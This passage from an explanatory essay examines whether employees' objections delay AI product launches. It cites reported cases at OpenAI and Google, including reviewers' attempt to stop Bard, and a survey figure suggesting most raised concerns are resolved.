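Some of the best evidence that objections work comes from people with the authority to delay products. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had repeatedly delayed products, including search and voice features, because she thought they were not ready. "Not ready" can refer to quality as well as safety, so concern about risk may not explain every delay.

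Ordinary reviewers have had more mixed results. The New York Times reported that in early 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, altered their risk assessment, and Google launched Bard that March. Gennai said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these debates. If so, the reviewers influenced how Google launched Bard, even though they didn't stop it.

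An objection can also succeed after the person who made it has lost their job. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 on the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed after she opposed the launch of erotica on ChatGPT. The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, after staff and investors had raised concerns. Investors' doubts may have mattered more than hers, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time.

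Cases like these are probably undercounted, because a tester whose manager grants another two weeks has no reason to contact a reporter. Concerns ended satisfactorily for 79% of Doteveryone's respondents, which suggests that many objections may succeed without becoming public, though Doteveryone did not ask how many of those concerns had delayed a product.
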